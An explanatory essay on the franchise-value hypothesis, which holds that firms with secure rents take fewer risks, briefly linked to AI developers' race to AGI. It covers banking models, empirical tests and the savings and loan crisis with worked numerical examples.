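# The franchise-value hypothesis: do monopoly rents make firms more careful?

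## What franchise value is and why it might restrain risk

The franchise-value hypothesis is the claim that a firm with secure, above-normal profits takes fewer risks, because failure would cost it those profits. Economists developed the hypothesis for banks. Competition gives a bank's customers better terms, but it also reduces the profits that gave the bank a reason for caution, so a more competitive banking system could be more fragile. This is called the competition-fragility view, and economists have argued about it since the wave of American bank failures in the 1980s.

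The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and find that the danger depends on market structure as well as on technology. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both competing firms' profits, much as failure ends a bank's.

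### Rents and franchise value

In economics, a rent is profit above what is needed to keep a firm's capital and staff in their present use. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, count as rent only what remains after every cost, including the return investors require on their capital. Suppose a bank earns 8 per cent on its shareholders' money, and the shareholders could earn the same elsewhere at similar risk. The bank's accounts show a profit, but it earns no rent, and its owners would lose little if they had to withdraw their money and reinvest it.

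Franchise value is the present value of the future rents a firm expects to earn if it stays in business. Much of the banking literature calls it charter value, after the licence a bank needs to operate. It does not appear on a bank's balance sheet, so it must be estimated. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) cites an estimate of about $1.7 trillion, as of 2023, for one component alone, the ability of American banks to collect deposits at below-market interest rates.

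Demsetz and colleagues separate rents that come from protection, such as laws that keep competitors out of a town, from rents that belong to the particular bank, such as lower running costs or private knowledge of its borrowers gained over years of lending. Opening a market destroys the protected rents, but it may increase the rents of a well-run bank, which can now expand at the expense of badly run ones. More competition therefore need not reduce franchise value at every bank, and a test based only on the average bank can miss this.

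### Why a bank might gamble

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it. If the company's debts exceed its assets, the creditors absorb the difference. The owners therefore collect all the gain from a successful gamble but bear only part of the loss from a failed one. This tempts the owners of any company with debts to gamble, and the temptation is stronger at a bank, which runs almost entirely on borrowed money, most of it from depositors.

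Depositors might push back against a risky bank by demanding higher interest or withdrawing their money. Deposit insurance, which guarantees that depositors get their money back if the bank fails, removes most of their reason to do so. The result is moral hazard, which means taking risks whose cost others bear. Insurance worsens this problem but is not its only source. Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, find that even uninsured banks bid too much for deposits when competition is intense and a failure does a lot of damage to the rest of society.

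Demsetz and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and little or no franchise value. It lends to a risky high-tech start-up. Repayment would bring a large profit, default would cost the owners very little, and the insured depositors have no reason to object. By luck, the start-up grows to lead its industry, and the lending relationship becomes a source of steady profit. The owners' characters and the law have not changed, but the owners now have a franchise they would lose if the bank failed, so they will probably avoid further loans of that kind and add capital as a cushion.

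American lawmakers acted on a related idea long before anyone modelled it. According to Shughart's *A Public Choice Perspective of the Banking Act of 1933*, the Act created federal deposit insurance, reaffirmed existing limits on bank branches, banned interest on demand deposits (accounts that customers can empty at will) and let the Federal Reserve cap the rates its member banks paid on savings. Other rules of the decade restricted new banks in places that already had enough of them. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes an influential theory of the time that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and then bought bad securities to cover the interest. New York's banking superintendent, Joseph Broderick, called this competition one of the most "disturbing and disastrous" factors in the state's banking troubles. Deposit insurance added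 to the worry that banks would take too much risk if regulators left them alone.

Historians have since questioned that diagnosis. Limits on branching restricted competition, but they also weakened most banks by tying them to one area's economy. The rate caps hardly mattered at first. In 1936 Treasury bills generally paid less than a quarter of one per cent, while the cap on savings deposits was 2½ per cent. In 1955 bills still paid only 1¾ per cent under the same cap. A ceiling so far above market rates cannot have added much to bank profits, so the extra rent from rate caps was probably only a small part of what kept banks safe in those decades.

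Deposit insurance alone does not explain the timing of the later trouble either. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, points out that the insurance had existed since 1933, yet widespread insolvency appeared only in the 1980s, after regulators had removed much of the protection from competition. A slow loss of franchise value would account for the delay. Keeley (1990) tested this explanation in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*.

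### The condition for prudence

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) modeled the argument as a choice that a bank faces every year. The bank offers depositors an interest rate and invests their deposits in one of two assets. The prudent asset pays a certain return. The gambling asset pays more if it succeeds and much less if it fails, and has a lower average return than the prudent asset. At the end of the year, a regulator inspects the books and closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full. The regulator sees the investment's result but cannot fully monitor the bank's choice beforehand.

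Four quantities determine whether the bank gambles. A prudent bank earns a rent of P a year. A gambling bank expects to earn G a year, averaged over success and failure, and survives each year with probability s. The discount factor d is the value today of one dollar of profit a year from now.

A bank that is prudent for ever is worth P + dP + d²P and so on, which adds up to P/(1 − d). That sum is its franchise value. A bank that gambles every year must survive each gamble to collect the next year's profit, so its stream shrinks by the factor ds each year instead of d, and its worth is G/(1 − ds). Prudence pays if

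P/(1 − d) ≥ G/(1 − ds).

Multiplying out gives P(1 − ds) ≥ G(1 − d). Since 1 − ds equals (1 − d) + d(1 − s), the condition rearranges to

G − P ≤ d(1 − s) × P/(1 − d).

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one year. The right side is the expected loss, which is the probability of failure, 1 − s, times the franchise value that failure would destroy, discounted because the loss begins next year. The bank stays prudent as long as the left side is no larger than the right.

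Bizzotto (2016), in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, presents students with a simplified version in which the bank has no capital of its own and a failed gamble returns nothing. For example, a bank might hold $100 of deposits and pay 4 per cent on them. The prudent asset turns the $100 into $106, so P = 2. The gamble turns it into $107.33 nine times out of ten and into nothing the tenth time, so s = 0.9 and G = 0.9 × 3.33 = 3. With d = 0.95, franchise value is 2/0.05 = 40. Gambling would add 1 to this year's profit at an expected cost of 0.95 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.8, so the bank is prudent.

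Now competition for deposits pushes the rate up to 5.5 per cent, which cuts the margin by 1.5. The prudent bank's rent falls to 0.5. The gambling bank's expected profit falls only to 1.65, because it pays the higher rate only in the nine years out of ten when the gamble succeeds, and the insurer pays in the tenth. Franchise value is down to 10 and the expected loss to 0.95, while the gain from gambling has risen to 1.15, so the bank gambles.

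| | Deposit rate 4% | Deposit rate 5.4% | Deposit rate 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent profit, P | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected gambling profit, G | 3 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Franchise value, P/(1 − d) | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| Gain from gambling, G − P | 1 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Expected loss from gambling | 3.8 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| The bank's choice | prudent | indifferent | gambles |

Most of the change comes from the shrinking franchise, since the expected loss drops by 2.85 and the gain rises by only 0.15. The middle column shows that the bank can lose 70 per cent of its rent without changing its behaviour, but a further small loss then makes it switch to the risky choice. Suarez, whose model lets the bank choose its level of risk from a range, finds the same kind of jump from safe to risky and suggests that it could explain why solvency problems in a banking system seem to appear without warning. This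 makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a modest fall in rents may have no visible effect at banks far from the threshold and a large effect at those already close to it.

Strong enough competition always pushes the deposit rate past the threshold. In the model, as depositors move more readily between banks, the rate rises towards the full return on the prudent asset, which here is 6 per cent, above the threshold of 5.4 per cent. At the limit, P, franchise value and the right-hand side of the condition are all zero. Suarez concludes that closing failed banks does nothing to discipline them under perfect competition, because a closed bank loses nothing of value.

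A bank's patience matters as much as its profit. If d were 0.8 instead of 0.95, the bank with the original rent of 2 would have a franchise value of only 10 and an expected loss of 0.8, so it would gamble to gain an extra 1. With d at 0.98, even the bank with a rent of 0.5 would be prudent. High rents restrain a firm only if the people running it give weight to future rents.

The example also shows how the bank's gamble harms others. The higher deposit rate gives depositors an extra $1.50 a year, but once the bank gambles, the average return on the $100 falls from $106 to $96.60. The bank's expected profit is only slightly lower than before competition arrived, at $1.65 instead of $2. Most of the cost falls on the deposit insurer, whose expected bill in the first year is $10.55.

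### Capital, rate caps and double liability

Hellmann and colleagues describe franchise value as intangible capital. Tangible capital is the owners' own money in the bank, and the usual remedy for gambling is to require more of it. A failed gamble then wipes out the owners' money along with the depositors', which makes gambling less attractive. But the owners could usually earn more on that money elsewhere, and the difference reduces the bank's annual rent and therefore its franchise value.

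The second effect can be large. Suppose the bank that pays 5.5 per cent and gambles keeps its deposit rate there. If its owners could earn only 6 per cent elsewhere, the same as on the prudent asset, a little over $2 of capital for every $100 of deposits would make the bank prudent again. If they could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, it would take about $11, and the cost of that capital would use up almost all of the rent. At 12 per cent, each added dollar of capital weakens the reason for caution more than it strengthens it. Hellmann and colleagues prove more generally that a higher capital requirement increases the incentive of sufficiently farsighted banks to gamble.

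They favour combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. In the example, any ceiling below 5.4 per cent keeps the bank prudent even with no capital. A bank that means to gamble also expects a higher margin on each deposit this year, so it wants more deposits and can attract them by paying slightly over the going rate. A ceiling prevents this even when it is above what prudent banks pay, so the caps of the 1930s and 1950s may have done some good even though they did not bind. Restricting the number of banks also raises franchise value, but it leaves each bank free to outbid the others. Ceilings do not preserve the whole rent, however. When American caps did start to bind, banks competed for customers with toasters and umbrellas, as Federal Reserve History recounts, and with services priced below cost.

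The argument so far is theoretical and assumes that owners respond to how much they could lose. One historical comparison bears on that assumption without involving rents. Before 1933, most American states imposed double liability on bank shareholders: if the bank failed, they lost their shares and also owed a penalty of up to the shares' par or paid-in value. Other states had ordinary limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate et al., 2021) compares similar-sized, neighbouring banks under the two rules during the Great Depression. The rate of distress, which covers suspensions, rescues by acquisition and emergency share issues, was 29 per cent higher under limited liability. Because the penalty fell due only after a failure, it could not have kept a bank solvent the way extra capital does, so any effect had to come through behaviour.

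It is less clear whose behaviour limited liability changed. Just before the Depression, banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than other banks. They may have made riskier loans in ways their balance sheets do not show, or gambled after their first losses. Depositors may also have run from these banks sooner, which would be little evidence of how cautious the owners were. Aldunate suspects that the effect came mainly through directors and managers, who in the 1920s typically held large stakes in their own banks. If so, franchise value should restrain a company less when the people who choose its risks own little of it.

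### What the argument assumes

The condition for prudence holds under assumptions that fit some industries much better than others. Four of these assumptions matter most in the cases that follow.

- The firm already holds the rents. P arrives every year that the bank stays open, whether or not it beats anyone. FirstRisk Bank before its lucky loan was in the opposite position, with no franchise to lose and a chance of winning one, and it gambled. Profits that a firm can only get by taking a risk are a reason to take it.

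- Failure ends the rents. In the model the regulator catches every insolvent bank at the end of the year and shuts it. Real regulators sometimes leave such a bank open, and its owners may then gamble for resurrection, taking large risks because they keep any gains while others bear further losses. Rescues weaken the restraint too. If the owners in the first column of the table expected to keep their franchise after three failures out of four, their expected loss would fall from 3.8 to 0.95, and they would gamble in spite of their rents. Selling a failed bank to a new owner is different, because the old owners lose the franchise all the same.

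- The firm controls the risk. The bank in the model picks its asset and faces no other danger. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, did choose the long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but the run that finished it was its depositors' decision, and the San Francisco Fed notes that a run can destroy a franchise that would otherwise have helped to offset such losses. Borrowers have choices as well. De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2009), in *Financial Intermediation, Competition, and Risk*, summarise the leading counter-argument, the competition-stability view, in which competition lowers loan rates and borrowers respond by choosing safer projects.

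- The loss that matters is the firm's own. Matutes and Vives include in their model a social cost of failure that the bank does not pay, such as a breakdown in payments between banks or the spread of panic to healthy ones. A cost of this kind is an external loss, and it has no place in the condition for prudence. Make it ten times larger and every number in the table stays the same. Franchise value makes a bank careful only in proportion to what its owners would lose, which may be far less than the damage its failure does to everyone else.

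## American banks after the branching laws changed: the first test

Keeley tried to explain why bank failures surged only in the 1980s, half a century after federal deposit insurance began. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged every bank the same rate per dollar of deposits, however risky its loans, so banks paid nothing extra for taking more risk. Yet in the 1970s the FDIC's expenses were only about $50 million to $200 million a year, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987). Then about 120 banks failed in 1985, which the San Francisco Fed's *The Health of Banks and Thrifts* (1986) describes as the largest number since the Great Depression.

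*Deregulation and Bank Financial Policy* (Marcus, 1984) had already offered a theory. As in the later model by Hellmann and colleagues, the owners weigh the gain from a gamble against the franchise they could lose, so deregulation that shrinks the franchise makes gambling more attractive. Their choice also depends on how far the bank's capital keeps it from insolvency. If an inspection finds the bank solvent, the owners keep its assets minus its debts, plus the franchise, and otherwise they get nothing.

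### Keeley's test

Two sets of laws had kept American banks out of one another's territory. Before 1970 about two-thirds of the states restricted branching within their borders, and no state let an out-of-state holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) buy its banks. Demsetz and colleagues report that two-thirds of the states relaxed their branching rules between 1975 and 1992, and that by the early 1990s every state but Hawaii had joined an arrangement that let holding companies own banks across state lines. Meanwhile, cash machines let banks reach customers without building full branches, and money market funds offered savers a close substitute for a deposit.

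Keeley followed 85 large holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured franchise value by Tobin's q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its debts, divided by the book value of its assets. If a company's assets have a book value of $500 million, and its shares and debts together come to $520 million, its q is 1.04. Keeley took the extra $20 million to be the value of the franchise, which the balance sheet leaves out. Average q fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s.

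Keeley used changes in state branching and interstate laws to isolate the movements in q that came from competition, since no single bank chose the laws it faced. He measured risk by the capital ratio, with capital valued at the share price, and by the interest rate a company paid on large certificates of deposit. These fixed-term deposits are too big for deposit insurance to cover in full, so holders can lose money if the bank fails, and they demand more interest from a bank they think is risky. Companies with a higher q had more capital and paid less on these deposits. Keeley concluded that competition had lowered franchise value, and that banks had responded by cutting capital and buying riskier assets.

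The capital result is weaker than it looks, because the share price is used to calculate both q and the capital ratio. Take a bank with $100 of assets on its books and $94 of debts. If its franchise is worth nothing, its shares are worth $6, its q is 1.00 and its capital ratio is 6 per cent. If investors decide that the franchise is worth $5, the shares rise to $11, q rises to 1.05 and the capital ratio at market values rises to 10.5 per cent, even though the owners have added no money and the loans are the same. Using the laws to predict q does not solve this problem, since a law that lowers the share price lowers both numbers. The interest rate on large deposits is better evidence, but depositors may accept a lower rate from a bank with a valuable franchise simply because they expect another bank to buy it if it gets into trouble.

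The effect of the laws can also be explained in other ways. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* blames Congress and the regulators for loosening the rules on banks without reforming deposit insurance. On that account, banks took more risk partly because they were freer to, whether or not their rents had fallen. A state might also have relaxed its rules because its banks were already in trouble, a problem that later studies of entry rules handle better. And Jayaratne and Strahan, as cited in Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005), found that loan losses fell after states permitted statewide branching, which is hard to reconcile with banks generally becoming reckless.

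Keeley's sample also differed from most of the banks that failed, which were small. He studied large listed companies because Tobin's q requires a share price. In early 1986, when failures were at a post-Depression high, the San Francisco Fed noted that the shares of large banks and thrifts had been doing remarkably well. Keeley's results are some evidence of how large banks responded to a loss of rents, but they explain the wave of failures only if small banks behaved the same way.

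### Does the restraint show up in later data?

Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1986 to 1994 with more than 100 holding companies, which held a little less than half of the country's banking assets. Their main measure of risk was how much a company's share price swung from week to week. They measured q at the start of each year and risk during the year, and they allowed for company size and for income growth in the states where each company operated. An increase in franchise value equal to 1 per cent of assets was associated with about 3.6 per cent less share-price volatility. The share price of a company whose franchise was worth 5 per cent of its assets was about 18 per cent less volatile than that of a similar company with no franchise value. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the effect was somewhat smaller but still clear.

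Some of this result, too, could be arithmetic. The average q in the sample was 1.02 and the average capital ratio was 6 per cent, so the shares of a typical company with $100 of assets were worth about $8. If its franchise became $1 more valuable and did not itself fluctuate, a $1 change in the value of its loans would move the shares by 11.1 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent. Volatility would fall by about 11 per cent without any change in the company's behaviour. Real franchises do fluctuate, which makes the effect smaller, but an estimate of 3.6 per cent is still well within the range that could arise this way. Demsetz and colleagues also ran the comparison holding the capital ratio fixed, but they measured capital at book value, so the problem remains.

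Their balance-sheet results are more informative. Companies with more franchise value held more book capital and spread their lending more evenly across real estate, consumer, commercial and other loans. The differences were modest. For a company with average capital, a franchise worth 5 per cent of assets was associated with a capital ratio of about 6.2 to 6.4 per cent instead of 6 per cent. These companies did not appear to make fewer loans, or fewer of the relatively risky commercial loans. Demsetz and colleagues suggest that changing the loan book may be costly, and that lending relationships are a source of franchise value, which could hide a shift towards safety.

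They also checked whether banks guard less against industry-wide risk than against risk specific to one company, since the government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble together. Franchise value went with about the same reduction in both. The same economists examined conflicts between owners and managers in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997). The link between franchise value and risk held up when they allowed for how much of the company its managers owned.

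Furlong and Kwan studied a much larger sample of 626 listed holding companies, using quarterly data from 1986 to 2003. They measured franchise value as the market value of a company's shares divided by their book value. To reduce the danger that risk was driving franchise value, they first predicted this ratio from each company's efficiency and its mix of income, loans and deposits, and then used the prediction to explain risk. Over the whole period, companies with higher predicted franchise value had more capital, fewer overdue loans and less company-specific share volatility.

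When Furlong and Kwan analysed each quarter separately, however, they found that the link was strong until about 1995 and then faded. Among large companies, franchise value no longer predicted capital, and for companies of every size its link with overdue loans largely disappeared, returning only weakly towards the end. Yet franchise values had risen. For large companies, the ratio tended towards a level about three times as high in 1992–99 as in 1986–91, and for the rest about twice as high. If having more to lose always made companies more careful, the link should have strengthened in the 1990s.

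Their explanation is that banks had become too well capitalised for the franchise to matter much, which follows from Marcus's model. Suppose a bank owes $100 at an inspection a year from now, the safe interest rate is 4 per cent, and the value of the bank's assets has a volatility of 5 per cent a year (the figures Furlong and Kwan use). If the assets are worth $102 today, a little extra risk benefits the owners unless the franchise is worth more than about $4.10. With assets of $106 the break-even point is about $2.50, and with $110 about $1.80. So capital and franchise value reinforce each other in discouraging risk, but only up to a point. Beyond that, failure is so unlikely that neither has much effect. With a franchise worth $5, raising volatility from 5 to 6 per cent costs the owners about 5 cents when assets are $106, about half that at $110 and almost nothing at $120.

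That is a reasonable explanation for a weakening link, but it cannot explain the reversal that De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found among American holding companies from 1995 to 2023. A higher q predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, and he rejects the franchise-value hypothesis for this sample. His period begins about when Furlong and Kwan saw the restraint fade, so his result does not contradict Keeley's for the 1970s and early 1980s.

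The choice of years is probably not the whole explanation. De Nicolo’ and Zotova, in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, an earlier version of the project, covered 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. They estimated from the data whether the relationship changed at some level of q, and found a turning point near 1. Above it, where investors put a positive value on the franchise, a higher q predicted a higher risk of insolvency. They also fitted Marcus's model to realistic numbers and concluded that the restraint would outweigh the incentive to take risks only if rents were implausibly high. The example above suggests why. A franchise worth 2 per cent of assets, the average in Demsetz's sample, falls just short of the $2.50 that the bank with $106 of assets needs. But the result depends heavily on the volatility of bank assets, which nobody observes directly. If volatility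 is 3 per cent instead of 5, the break-even point drops to about 90 cents and the same franchise is more than enough.

De Nicolò's models include the incentive for owners with more to lose to be careful, but rents also have other effects. In his industry model with Zotova, a bank has to divide its effort between earning rents and managing risk, and higher rents pull effort away from risk management. In the 2025 paper, banks with higher rents also have higher operating costs, which would fit with protected banks becoming lax. A bank might be less tempted to gamble and still end up riskier because it is badly run.

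### What Tobin's q measures

The dispute is harder to settle because q does not measure only rents. The "replacement cost" in its denominator is an accounting figure, and banks can be slow to write down bad loans. Investors mark down the shares sooner. A bank that has already made many bad loans will therefore have a low q and a high risk of failure, and a researcher may conclude that the low q caused the risk. Furlong and Kwan found average market-to-book ratios well below 1 around 1989 and 1990, when interest rates were rising and banks had problem loans. These ratios probably reflected losses that the accounts had not yet recorded. They cannot mean that the right to future rents was worth less than zero, because the owners could always decline to use it. Measuring q at the start of the year, as Demsetz and colleagues did, helps only if the bank does not already hold the bad loans then.

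Government guarantees have the opposite effect. If investors expect a rescue, or if the insurance is underpriced for the risk, part of the share price is the value of being able to pass losses on to others, and that part grows as the bank takes more risk. So a high q can result from gambling, and De Nicolò finds that rents from guarantees are associated with higher q. This may explain some of the difference between his results and the earlier ones, particularly if investors came to see the largest banks as too big to fail. Furlong and Kwan suspect that the 1991 banking law, which set out the conditions for such a rescue, may have encouraged that belief.

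Good management is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Furlong and Kwan's data, efficiency was the most reliable predictor of franchise value for banks of every size in every period, while the mix of loans had little consistent effect. But a bank that keeps its costs down is probably also good at choosing borrowers and chasing late payments, so it would have fewer bad loans even if its managers did not care about protecting future profits. Predicting franchise value from efficiency, as Furlong and Kwan do, therefore does not show whether banks are careful because they fear losing rents or because they are well run. The distinction matters a great deal for the competition-fragility view, since opening a market to competitors removes protected rents but does not make managers less competent.

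Growth prospects also raise q. A bank expanding into a booming market may have a high share price and a risky loan book for the same reason, and its expected profits may depend on taking the risk. Estimating a particular source of rent directly avoids some of these problems. The ECB (2025) did this for 88 large euro-area banks, calculating a franchise value per euro of deposits instead of inferring it from share prices. This measure excludes expected growth elsewhere in the business, but it also excludes rents from lending.

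### Capital requirements or deposit-rate ceilings

If rents do restrain banks, a regulator might want to protect those rents. Hellmann and colleagues worry that the cost of capital requirements reduces franchise value, so they want a ceiling on deposit rates as well.

Repullo (2004), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power, and Risk-Taking in Banking*, reaches a different answer because he lets deposit rates adjust. In his model, requiring every bank to hold more capital raises all their costs, and they pay depositors less until their margins return to their previous level, so franchise value survives and depositors bear the cost. If the banks in the earlier example did the same, about $2 of capital per $100 of deposits would stop them gambling, compared with about $11 when deposit rates stayed fixed and owners could earn 10 per cent elsewhere.

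Repullo prefers a capital requirement that varies with risk. If the regulator demands capital only against the gambling asset, a prudent bank pays nothing and keeps its whole franchise, while a bank that wants to gamble has to put up its own money. In the example, a requirement of about $1.50 per $100 of deposits deters it. A requirement of about $1.30 on the gamble alone works even if the owners could earn 12 per cent elsewhere, the case in which a uniform requirement backfired. In Repullo's model, risk-based requirements always remove the incentive to gamble without lowering deposit rates. A ceiling on deposit rates set above the going rate also avoids lowering them, but it does not always remove the incentive to gamble.

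The regulator has to be able to recognise a gamble, though, and a bank has a strong incentive to make a risky loan look safe. A deposit rate is much easier to check, but savers can avoid a ceiling on it by moving their money elsewhere. By the late 1970s they could move it to money market funds, and by the mid-1980s the American ceilings were gone.

American regulators chose to rely on capital requirements. From the early 1990s the first Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank regulation, tied the capital a bank needed to the riskiness of its assets. The 1991 law told the FDIC to intervene sooner at weak banks and to charge riskier ones more for insurance. By the time Furlong and Kwan wrote, 97 per cent of American banks counted as well capitalised. Franchise values had risen over the same years, so the extra capital had not visibly reduced the rents, although mergers and better technology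 were also raising bank profits. Furlong and Kwan report that economists generally saw the 1991 reforms as a step in the right direction, but thought that poor measures of bank capital and bank risk greatly weakened them.

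## The savings and loan crisis

The commercial banks that Keeley studied lost much of their protection from competition while most were still solvent. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, lost their protection and most of their capital within the same few years. Their collapse fits the franchise-value hypothesis, because reckless lending followed deregulation, but the loss of capital could also explain it. An owner whose capital is gone has a reason to gamble even if competition is no stronger than before.

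### Long mortgages and short deposits

A thrift took in savings that customers could withdraw at short notice, and lent the money to home buyers for decades at a fixed interest rate. In 1980 there were about 4,000 federally insured thrifts with $604 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997). Four-fifths were mutuals, which legally belong to their depositors, and the rest had shareholders. Thrifts had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also ran their deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

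Thrifts were profitable as long as they paid less on deposits than they earned on mortgages, and federal ceilings on deposit rates helped keep them profitable. After 1979 market interest rates rose to record levels. Savers could earn much more in money market funds, so thrifts had to pay more or lose their deposits, while their old mortgages still paid the old rates. In the FDIC's example, a $100,000 mortgage at 8 per cent might have been worth only $80,000 at market rates, but the thrift still owed its depositors the full $100,000.

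Thrifts together earned $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible capital, which excludes accounting entries such as goodwill, fell from 5.3 per cent of assets to 0.5 per cent. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts holding about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent on this measure. The true position was worse, because the books showed old mortgages at face value. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, put the industry's shortfall at more than $100 billion at the start of the decade. Most of the thrifts had made ordinary home loans, which were enough to produce these losses without any gambling.

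### From deregulation to the clean-up

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had $6.3 billion. Many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, so they kept the thrifts open and gave them new ways to make money.

- In 1980 Congress began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It also let federally chartered thrifts lend for buying land, developing it and building on it. The Bank Board cut the minimum net worth from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent, and in January 1982 to 3 per cent.

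- In 1981 and 1982 the Bank Board relaxed its accounting rules. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years. One that took over an insolvent thrift could record the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over as long as 40 years.

- In 1982 the Bank Board dropped the rule that a federally chartered thrift with shareholders must have at least 400 of them, so one person could now own a thrift. Congress removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value, which let thrifts lend developers the whole appraised cost of a project. California, Florida and Texas gave their state-chartered thrifts even more freedom.

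- From 1983 to 1985 thrifts expanded fast. Their assets grew by 56 per cent, more than twice the rate at banks. Regulators approved nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, and the rules let a new one turn $2 million of capital into $1.3 billion of assets within a year. Supervision was weakest in the same period. When the Bank Board moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, the number of examinations in the district fell by a third.

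Interest rates fell sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, but thrifts with about 35 per cent of the industry's assets were still insolvent on the tangible measure. In 1986 oil prices collapsed and Congress withdrew tax breaks for property investors. Property values dropped across the Southwest, and by the end of the year FSLIC itself was insolvent. Congress let FSLIC borrow more in 1987, but not enough. In 1988 FSLIC dealt with 222 thrifts, mostly by offering notes, guarantees and tax breaks to buyers, which cost more in the end than cash would have. In August 1989 Congress abolished FSLIC and the Bank Board and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to close failed thrifts with public money.

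From 1986 to 1995, 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets failed, and the clean-up ultimately cost $152.9 billion, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000). Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this and the thrift industry paid the rest. Some published estimates ran as high as $500 billion. Curry and Shibut point out that some analysts overstated the cost by adding decades of interest to the sum borrowed, which is like saying that a $100,000 house cost $300,000 because of the interest on its mortgage.

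### Three explanations

According to the franchise-value hypothesis, thrifts became less careful once competition reduced the steady profits they had earned under caps on deposit rates and limits on new entrants. Another explanation, gambling for resurrection, is that owners took risks because rising interest rates had already wiped out their stake and only a lucky bet could restore it. This explanation requires no change in competition. Akerlof and Romer argue that many owners were looting their thrifts rather than gambling, taking out more money than the thrifts were worth and leaving the insurer to pay the debts.

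| | Lost franchise value | Gambling for resurrection | Looting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thrifts took risks | Those with the most competitors, including solvent ones | Insolvent or nearly insolvent ones, whatever their competition | Those whose owners could extract more than the thrift was worth |
| When | As rate ceilings ended and new thrifts opened | From about 1981, once capital had gone | Mainly after 1982, when accounting was lax and one person could own a thrift |
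| What they bought | Risky assets with a high return if they succeeded | Long shots big enough to restore solvency | Assets that showed a high income at once, even if they were sure to fail |

All three predict a surge of bad lending after 1982, so the surge itself cannot show which is right.

### Why an insolvent thrift takes a losing bet

Suppose a thrift owes its insured depositors $100 at the end of the year. If it invests safely, its assets keep their present value. Its owners could instead move $20 of the assets into a building project that returns $40 one time in four and $10 otherwise. The project returns $17.50 on average, for an average loss of $2.50.

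If the thrift has assets of $95 and plays safe, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $5. If it takes the bet and wins, its assets rise to $115 and the owners keep $15. If it loses, they fall to $85 and the insurer pays $15. The bet is therefore worth $3.75 to the owners but raises the insurer's expected payout from $5 to $11.25. A thrift with $110 of assets would turn down the same bet, because its owners would bear the whole expected loss.

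Now suppose that the thrift also has a franchise worth $8, which the owners keep only if they can repay the depositors in full.

| Assets | Owners' expected value, no franchise | Owners' expected value, $8 franchise |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | Safe 10, bet 7.50: plays safe | Safe 18, bet 15.50: plays safe |
| $102 | Safe 2, bet 5.50: bets | Safe 10, bet 7.50: plays safe |
| $95 | Safe 0, bet 3.75: bets | Safe 0, bet 5.75: bets |

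The franchise changes the decision only for a thrift that is weak but still solvent. It makes the bet more attractive to an insolvent thrift, which can keep the franchise only by winning. By the end of 1982, thrifts holding about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent, and protecting their rents would not have made their owners more careful.

### Looting

A thrift owner who gambles on a risky project still wants it to succeed, so he has reason to check the borrower and keep costs down. Akerlof and Romer point out that many failed thrifts did neither, and that some did not even ask borrowers to fill in a loan application.

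Akerlof and Romer's model compares the most that a thrift would be worth if its owners ran it well with the most that they can take out of it, net of the expected cost of being caught. If they can take out more than the thrift would be worth, they loot it and let it fail, even if it was solvent when they started. Otherwise, they run it properly. Owners who loot a thrift also stop caring whether its investments are any good, so the damage can be much larger than their own gain. Franchise value is part of what a well-run thrift is worth, so it discourages looting as well as gambling. Akerlof and Romer call the old ceilings on deposit rates the "last vestige of franchise value" that had helped to deter looters.

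Construction loans let a thrift report profits, and pay them out to its owners, before the borrower had paid anything. The FDIC gives the example of a developer who wants $1 million for two years. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the extra $280,000 as interest and fees. It reports this as income, and the loan cannot go into default until the reserve for interest runs out. Suppose the owners have put up $3 for every $100 of such loans. A fee of $2.50 and a margin of $3 over the cost of deposits give a reported profit of $5.50 in the first year. If the owners take that profit as a dividend, they have recovered more than they invested, and the books still show $3 of capital.

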